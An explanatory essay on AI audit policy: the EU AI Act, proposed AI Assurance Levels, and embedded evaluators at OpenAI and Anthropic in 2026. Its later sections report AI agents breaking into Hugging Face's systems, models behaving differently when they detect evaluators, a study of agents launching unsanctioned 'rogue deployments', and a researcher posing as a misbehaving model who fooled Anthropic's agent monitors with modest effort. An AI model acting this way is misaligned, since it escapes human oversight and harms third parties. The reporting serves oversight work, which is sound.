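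Suppose such a woman complains, and the national authority investigates. It reads the vendor's documents and test data, submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the break, and finds that the tool ranks the CV with the break lower. It then requests the source code, which is a few pages of ordinary instructions to the model. The cause is probably in the model, but the vendor has never had the model's weights or training data.

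Under the amended Act, the vendor and the developer must have a written agreement on the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the vendor needs to comply, and breaking this duty can lead to a fine. If the authority still cannot get what it needs about the model, it can turn to the AI Office. Under the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, the office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, which may not include the model's weights.

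The authority may not need the model's weights. The paired CVs already show that the tool penalises career breaks, and the authority could tell the vendor to fix or withdraw it whatever the cause. The weights would be more useful to whoever has to repair the model. The woman could also ask the employer to explain the decision under data protection law, as CK did over his phone contract.

If the developer sold its own CV tool instead, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, and one investigator could trace the fault from the tool into the model. The Act makes exceptions to this arrangement, including for critical infrastructure and some financial services, but not for hiring.

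### What applies in December 2026

The power to evaluate general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. Until the new dates, authorities will have little reason to use the source code power in Article 74, because it exists to check compliance with these duties.

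An article on Mondaq warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the Omnibus did not delay the rules on chatbots and deepfakes. The ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026. A short grace period ended the same day for older systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and their providers must now mark the output as artificial.

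The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Its maker can keep selling new copies in the meantime. If the vendor's CV tool launched in November 2027, it could therefore avoid the rules for years. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, which would give the vendor a reason to keep an old one. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

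### Do fixed classes miss risky uses?

A list of uses can cover only the dangers its drafters foresaw. The original Act did not explicitly ban apps that undress people in photographs, so a new law had to add the ban. Companion chatbots for lonely people still fall outside the eight areas. Unless the maker sells such a chatbot as a medical device, its main duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

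The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the existing areas, which would not help with the companion chatbot. The general-purpose classes depend on a model's capabilities, so they apply however people use it. This addresses catastrophic risks better than everyday ones, as the CV tool shows.

The best argument for fixed classes is probably that they are predictable. A company can usually look up its class before it builds anything, whereas the cost-benefit calculation for the sepsis alarm needs figures that nobody has. But fixed classes also mean that regulators will often respond late to new consumer products.

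### Is self-assessment too weak?

A company that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it. Epic reported much better accuracy for its sepsis alarm than the Michigan researchers measured. Epic may have believed its figures, which suggests that honest self-assessment can fail too.

Under the Act, authorities can later check a company's self-assessment. The company must keep its documentation, which an authority can compare with the data and the system. If companies prove too lenient with themselves, Article 43 lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven Annex III areas. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to take on the extra products.

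That condition is reasonable, given how slowly member states have built the assessment system. Requiring a notified body for every CV tool would be expensive, and it would not fully solve the problem because the company chooses and pays the body. But the case for self-assessment depends heavily on how often authorities inspect the files, and they cannot check Annex III systems against the high-risk duties before December 2027.

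## AI Assurance Levels: four proposed depths for auditing frontier companies

The AI Act determines who has to check a system, but the finished assessment has no grade showing how much a reader should trust it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed such a grade with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection of a company that may be trying to cheat.

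The proposal came out with the launch of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit think tank in the United States. Its co-founder Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, mostly on policy. He says in an interview with Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. AVERI wants to work out what a good audit requires and get companies and governments to adopt it. It doesn't intend to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions plans for some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

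### Why not publish everything, or trust the companies?

Some safety information is dangerous to publish, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon. Other information is hard to interpret without expert knowledge or the exact test conditions. Companies also choose what they publish, and can soften or omit bad results. Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less adequate over time, partly because companies may use their riskiest systems only internally.

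They still want transparency rules alongside audits. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is specific enough to test, and they find that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague.

Their case against self-assessment is that colleagues stop questioning shared assumptions, and that a company rushing to release a product pressures its safety staff to approve it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of excessive self-certification in aviation. They also note that government testers in Britain and the US have found problems in AI models that the developers fixed before release. Those testers had limited access, so this is better evidence for outside checks than for deep ones.

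### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. She might approve the main chatbot while a less restricted version, built for one customer, poses a greater risk. Her findings might go out of date when the company gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still fulfil it in innocent-looking pieces across several. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards she tested.

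Auditors should therefore examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have a model it hasn't shown the auditors.

### The four levels

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
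| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning and probabilities | Grey-box access to the main systems, with all safeguards removable | White-box access to all models | The same, with tamper-evident records of training and use |
| Company information | Organisation chart, written statements, a few internal documents | Safety documents, past incidents, computing records, some training data | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | The same, plus physical sites at short notice |
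| Staff interviews | Key staff, on who is responsible for what | Safety, security, policy and product staff | Anyone relevant | Anyone relevant, at short notice |
| What auditors take on trust | Most of what the company tells them | That their samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |
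| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors can find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or a glaring gap between a company's policies and its documents. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding goes out of date quickly and covers little beyond the one system. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call such a short check an audit.

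At AAL-2, auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its release checklists with what staff say happened, and use statistical signatures to check that customers get the model the auditors examined. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors could conclude that they reproduced the tests and that the company followed its own release procedure. They would probably miss a secret training run, or a fault in a department they didn't sample.

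At AAL-3, auditors can inspect the whole company by default. They review major decisions as the company makes them, and automated monitoring alerts them if a model's behaviour drifts. A certificate stops being valid when something important changes. Because the company's records account for its computing, the auditors could report that it has carried out no hidden training above an agreed size. Audits at this level should expose most concealment, but not a sophisticated fraud that corrupts the monitoring.

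AAL-4 auditors assume that the company has the money and the motive to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams work without relying on one another. They inspect sites unannounced, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think the US and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety, since neither would trust the other's claims.

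They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company could be, for example, one that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They also thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

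Kahn likens AAL-1 to the outside testing that AI companies already pay for, which is a little generous to the companies. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and found in December 2025 that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer gets. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also read an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

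Both levels that the paper recommends for now depend on the company being basically honest, which is awkward for a proposal based on distrust of self-assessment. Audits at these levels can still expose honest mistakes. For example, an AAL-2 audit would have had a good chance of catching Epic's inflated accuracy figures, because the auditors would have rerun the tests.

### A narrower scheme for dangerous abilities

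Charnock and colleagues, also writing in January, deal only with tests for dangerous abilities. Their three access levels, named AL1 to AL3, are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels.

| | What it adds | Security cost to the company | When it is called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to versions without safety training; written reasoning; filters that evaluators can switch off; basic facts about training and safeguards | An evaluator could misuse an unprotected model or leak ways around its safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
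| AL2 | Fine-tuning, probabilities and filter responses; a description of the company's own test methods | Leaks could reveal architecture, or fine-tuning data that helps people bypass safeguards | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Full access to activations; freer fine-tuning; a breakdown of the training data; complete internal test reports | An evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, and rivals could copy its data methods | A major jump when the release decision depends on the result, or when privacy tools make such access safe |

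AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly achieve AL2. In January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

A company can make up for some of what it withholds. If it can't spare much time, it can reveal the model's output probabilities, which give evaluators more information per query. But this doesn't always work, because a hidden trigger may be very hard to find with queries even if the evaluators have read all the training data.

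The condition about privacy tools concerns the chance of a leak, as in the sepsis calculation, and not how dangerous the model is.

The two schemes roughly match on model access up to AAL-3, although an AAL-1 auditor sees probabilities that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2. AAL-4 has no counterpart, since it mostly adds ways to check that the company has hidden nothing. An access level describes what evaluators received, while an assurance level is supposed to describe how sure they can be. For example, an evaluator could have AL3 access to one model without knowing that the company has another.

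### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its new model gives no serious help with biological weapons.

In an AAL-1 audit, specialists question the model with its filters off. After a month, the auditor could report that the specialists got no serious help from the version they tested. She would have to add that more skilled testers might have got more help, and that she relied on the company's account of how it trained the model.

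At AAL-2 she also reruns some of the company's biology tests, looks for signs that the model is hiding its abilities, and reads samples of the training data. She interviews the people who approved the release and confirms that customers have the same model. She could then say that the company's evidence supports its claim and that it followed its own rules. She might still miss a bad result that staff had deliberately hidden.

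An AAL-3 auditor could extend the claim to every model the company has, including those it uses only internally. She could also state that the company's computing records rule out a large model she hasn't seen, and keep the statement up to date as the company changes its products. At AAL-4, she could vouch for all of this even if the company had been trying to deceive her.

None of these auditors could be certain that the model would be useless to a real attacker, because no set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. Higher levels make it less likely that the company has misled the auditor, but they do much less to reduce the chance that everyone is using the wrong test.

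However, an auditor needs no level higher than AAL-1 to disprove the claim if the model gives her detailed, correct help in their first conversation.

### Do the levels measure confidence or effort?

Brundage and colleagues present the levels as grades of confidence but define them largely by time, access and methods. They also describe the levels as a menu based on auditors' effort. The *AuditBench* experiment showed that deeper access does not always produce better findings.

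Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, makes a related point to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). He argues that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The AALs partly meet this objection because interviews expand at each level.

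The best argument for the levels is that they also make clear what the auditor has taken on trust. It is more useful for a reader to know that the auditors assumed nobody was deceiving them than that they worked for six months. But this doesn't show how often such an audit misses a fault. To measure that, someone would have to plant known faults and count how many the auditors find, as the hidden-objective experiments did. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar test for the monitoring equipment, in which independent teams try to fool it. They also want researchers to measure whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

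A model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that leading models adapt to who they think they are talking to, and tend to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone. The levels as drafted deal mainly with deception by people, but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that auditors would eventually have to rule out deception by machines too. They wrote that sophisticated scheming by AI systems seemed at least a few months away.

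They call the AALs preliminary sketches. They want a body to turn these into standards, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies and can punish bad work. For now there is AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". As late as September, Krywko wrote that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit.

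Even a very reliable finding has no effect if the company ignores it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who formerly led responsible AI work at Meta, believes outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. AAL-3 lets an auditor examine any decision but doesn't let the auditor stop a release.

### Are there enough auditors?

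There are probably too few qualified auditors for the higher assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had 15 to 20. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which would make the shortage worse. AI companies also hire away many of the people who could do the work.

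In his interview with Kahn, Brundage proposes assembling "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. The January paper also proposes an accreditation scheme and extra training for academics, including graduate students who could use the income. Brundage and colleagues think these measures would probably be enough for broad coverage at the lower levels, but admit that the field could not immediately provide audits at the highest level for every frontier developer.

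Mixed teams seem a sensible way to start, since cybersecurity testers already know how to check whether someone could steal a model's weights. Those testers are less help in judging whether a model is hiding an ability, which few people know how to do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California, which passed a frontier AI law in 2025, will also need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

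AI can do some of the reading, but it isn't cheap. METR used it to investigate a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of the AI use at roughly $400,000, which is within the January estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, including staff. Investigating one incident isn't a typical audit, but the comparison suggests that the estimates may be low for companies whose agents produce that many records.

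### Does deep access make auditors dependent?

An auditor who needs a company's cooperation to see its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Brundage and colleagues recognise this pressure and propose stricter safeguards as access deepens. AAL-2 auditors would have to wait before moving between audit work and a job at the company, and would need income from several clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself.

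The income rule may be hard to follow. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Frontier developers are so few that a single contract could easily put a specialist firm over that limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher one.

Money is only part of the problem. They propose having auditors work inside the company as one way to achieve continuous monitoring, as US supervisors do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a similar arrangement in September, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who work and socialise with a company's staff may come to like them and find it hard to criticise them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also asks whether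 Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

Using several auditors at AAL-3 should help, especially if some of them work elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, which will be easier if the company can't shut them out of the next audit. A legal right of access, like the Commission's under the AI Act, would protect auditors better than rules about fees.

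AVERI has industry ties of its own. According to Brundage, its funders include an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier developers, and five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. No donor provides most of its money. These ties matter less for a think tank than for an auditor, but they would matter more if AVERI's pilots grew into regular audits.

### Do developers just behind the frontier escape?

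Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A system can therefore leave the scheme without becoming any safer. If the best models of January 2026 could give serious help with a biological weapon, a developer that first matched them in February 2027 would be 13 months behind and outside the scheme, although its model would be just as useful to an attacker.

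They concentrate on the leaders because people understand the newest abilities least. Auditors can also use what they learn from the leaders to improve tests and safeguards for weaker models that reach the same abilities later. This is a good argument for auditing the leaders first, but developers further back wouldn't have to use the improved safeguards.

The scheme also leaves out companies that only build products on someone else's model, and does not fully address models whose weights anyone can download. It could also miss a specialised biology model, because such a model might do badly on general tests and still be dangerous.

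Brundage and colleagues reply that the exact threshold hardly affects how an audit should work, and that regulators must be able to change it. They prefer to measure abilities because training compute, which the AI Act relies on, has become a poorer guide as developers improve models in other ways. They also suggest separate thresholds for particular dangers. These would cover the specialised biology model, and also the late developer if the thresholds stayed fixed as the frontier advanced.

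## Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 several leading AI companies gave outside evaluators access that no customer gets. The evaluators could use unreleased models, read internal documents and, in some cases, work at the company's offices as embedded evaluators. No law required this. Each company decided which evaluators to admit and what to show them, and had some say over what the evaluators published.

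### METR's pilot with four companies

In February the evaluation organisation METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. As Brundage and colleagues had recommended in January, METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models at release.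 According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

The companies could not veto the report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also leave the pilot without any announcement, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left because it disliked METR's findings.

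METR is unusually open about how this affected the report. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without readers being told. METR also left out a few unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them, which is the pressure that Brundage and colleagues expected, but it stands by its conclusions.

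The report also drew on a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had proposed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have detected the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An evaluator who could only query Anthropic's models from outside could not have tested the monitors, so the exercise is fairly good evidence that working inside a company can add to an evaluation.

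### Six days at OpenAI

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

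The investigators spoke to staff and received transcripts of the agents' activity, including raw reasoning. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

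The agreement covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack. It excluded three other questions:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well and planned the right fixes.

Nearly all the data came from a single week, although OpenAI had described related events before and after that week. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident or see it before publication.

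Three people could not have answered all of those questions in six days, and both METR and Greenblatt were open about the limits. But OpenAI had the most to lose on the questions that were excluded. Someone who heard only that outsiders had investigated the break-in might assume they had also approved the company's safeguards.

### The September pledges

The incident increased public worry about AI, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the access of an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise on 12 September. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later.

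On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter on what such promises should mean. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least five things:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them an amount that depends on their findings.
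2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only within a time limit.
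4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The last condition defines "employee-like access" as the access given to senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments, including the right to talk to relevant colleagues alone. Some signatories, such as Transluce's chief executive, work for organisations that companies might embed, so they have an interest in generous terms. The letter is still a useful standard, because the companies had proposed no detailed one of their own.

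Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The letter does not forbid this, since it rules out only payment that depends on the findings. But a firm paid by the company it evaluates probably cannot be confident of its funding after a damning report. The rule against other significant business could also be a problem for a consultancy of Accenture's size, because such firms often buy from AI companies and help clients use AI.

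A month later Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### The dispute over publication

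Two days before that announcement, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

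Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a right of approval over entire reports. Its usual practice is to take out confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers if the cuts were large.

Anthropic's rule for new firms is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said about editorial control. A new firm may well misread a complicated system, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, as the four companies did in METR's pilot. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block correct findings.

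According to Reuters, the companies worried most that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

This risk is greater than with older kinds of evaluation, because someone who spends months with a company's researchers may learn which methods worked and which failed. Someone who queries a model for a week learns little about how the company trained it. Knowledge of methods is easy to remember and hard to give back, like the short secrets in the court cases.

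The proposed measures have drawbacks too. Staff are less likely to speak freely while a colleague watches, and a ban on working at two companies would quickly use up the few evaluators available. By late November METR had agreements with both companies. It would have had to choose between them if such a ban applied to whole organisations, but could have kept both by using separate teams if it applied only to individuals.

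The other difficulty is that a company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions. For example, to find out whether a company's training rewards a model for deceiving people, an evaluator has to examine how the company scores the model's answers during training. A competitor would want the same information.

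Anthropic says one reason to use evaluators is that they can see commercially sensitive material, such as information about computing power and training, in confidence and tell the public what they conclude. This is reasonable as long as the public has good grounds to trust the evaluators.

### What redaction does to a conclusion

Two METR reports on Anthropic show how much readers may have to take on trust. In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend.

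METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

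An invented example shows why that last sentence matters. Suppose a company tests its monitoring with 15 staged attempts at misbehaviour. It publishes ten of them, of which the monitoring caught nine, and withholds the other five, of which it caught one. Readers of the public version would put the success rate at 90%, but it is ten out of 15, or 67%. They would have no reason to doubt the 90% unless the evaluator is allowed to say that the withheld cases looked worse, in which case they would know it is too high, though not by how much.

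In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

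In this case the public got the conclusion but not the best reasons for it. An outsider would have little chance of noticing if the true figure were one and a half times or three times. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the conclusion still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

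Anthropic had a serious reason for those cuts. If fast AI progress is itself a danger, publishing methods for speeding it up could do harm, and it would also help Anthropic's competitors. But the more a company redacts, the more readers must rely on the evaluator's reputation instead of evidence they can check, and the more it matters who chose and paid the evaluator.

A second evaluator with the same access could help by working out the figure independently and publishing only whether she agreed. The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition would make that possible.

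### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme, with four evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internal workings of AI models. For Goodfire and METR, the last two rows of the table show the general policy OpenAI described to NPR and Reuters.

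| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitor and debug training by analysing models' internals | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
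| What it may see | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems; approved staff | Models' internals | Partly trained versions of the model; transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; documents arguing that a model is safe |
| Extent | Six people for four months | Embedded researchers, who will publish some findings as they go | One training run at first; a test of monitoring may follow | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment may follow in 2027 |
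| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator say so? | Yes, and explain how the cuts affect its conclusions | Yes, if the cuts are large | Yes, if the cuts are large | Yes, if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions |

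The reinforcement learning listed in METR's column is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Models can learn to cheat at this stage if cheating earns a high score, so it is a sensible place to start looking. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will describe what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

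Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, which is a more serious restriction than ordinary redaction. Brundage and colleagues had warned that companies might keep their riskiest systems for internal use. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work on released models but fail on an internal one, it can publish only the first finding.

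The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. It also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives have not settled. This gives someone other than the company's managers a chance to act on bad news, but it does not help outsiders judge whether the committee responded well.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work could still be valuable, since outsiders have rarely if ever tried white-box methods on a closed model. But help with debugging counts as an audit only if someone also checks the model against stated criteria and reports the result.

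### What Apollo may repeat from a conversation

Interviewing staff is one of the main benefits of working inside a company, but Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits how it can use those interviews. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

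Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week because it was slowing down training. Apollo can't simply publish this. It can look for a gap in the monitoring records, which would establish the fact independently. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

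The rule has some merit. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and outsiders can later hold a company to a formal statement. The rule also does little damage if Apollo can get good records. It does more harm when nobody wrote the facts down, such as when a manager pressured someone to ignore a warning, because those facts can then be published only if the company is willing to confirm them.

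A second rule restricts this further. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This may well deter employees with serious complaints from getting in touch. These terms fall well short of the candid one-on-one conversations in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

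OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "an essential part of this pilot". This right matters because readers of METR's earlier pilot would not have known if a company had left early. Apollo's readers should at least know which questions Apollo could not answer.

### Is this what Altman promised?

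The evaluators probably did not get the employee-level access that Altman had offered. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. On the AAL scale, auditors would get internal messages about safety only at the third level, so their absence would be unremarkable in an ordinary audit, but it matters here because of Altman's offer.

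OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme because it brings in credible evaluators to study important questions and nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

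Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. A narrow start is sensible for something so new, but OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if the company had published a date or a condition for widening access.

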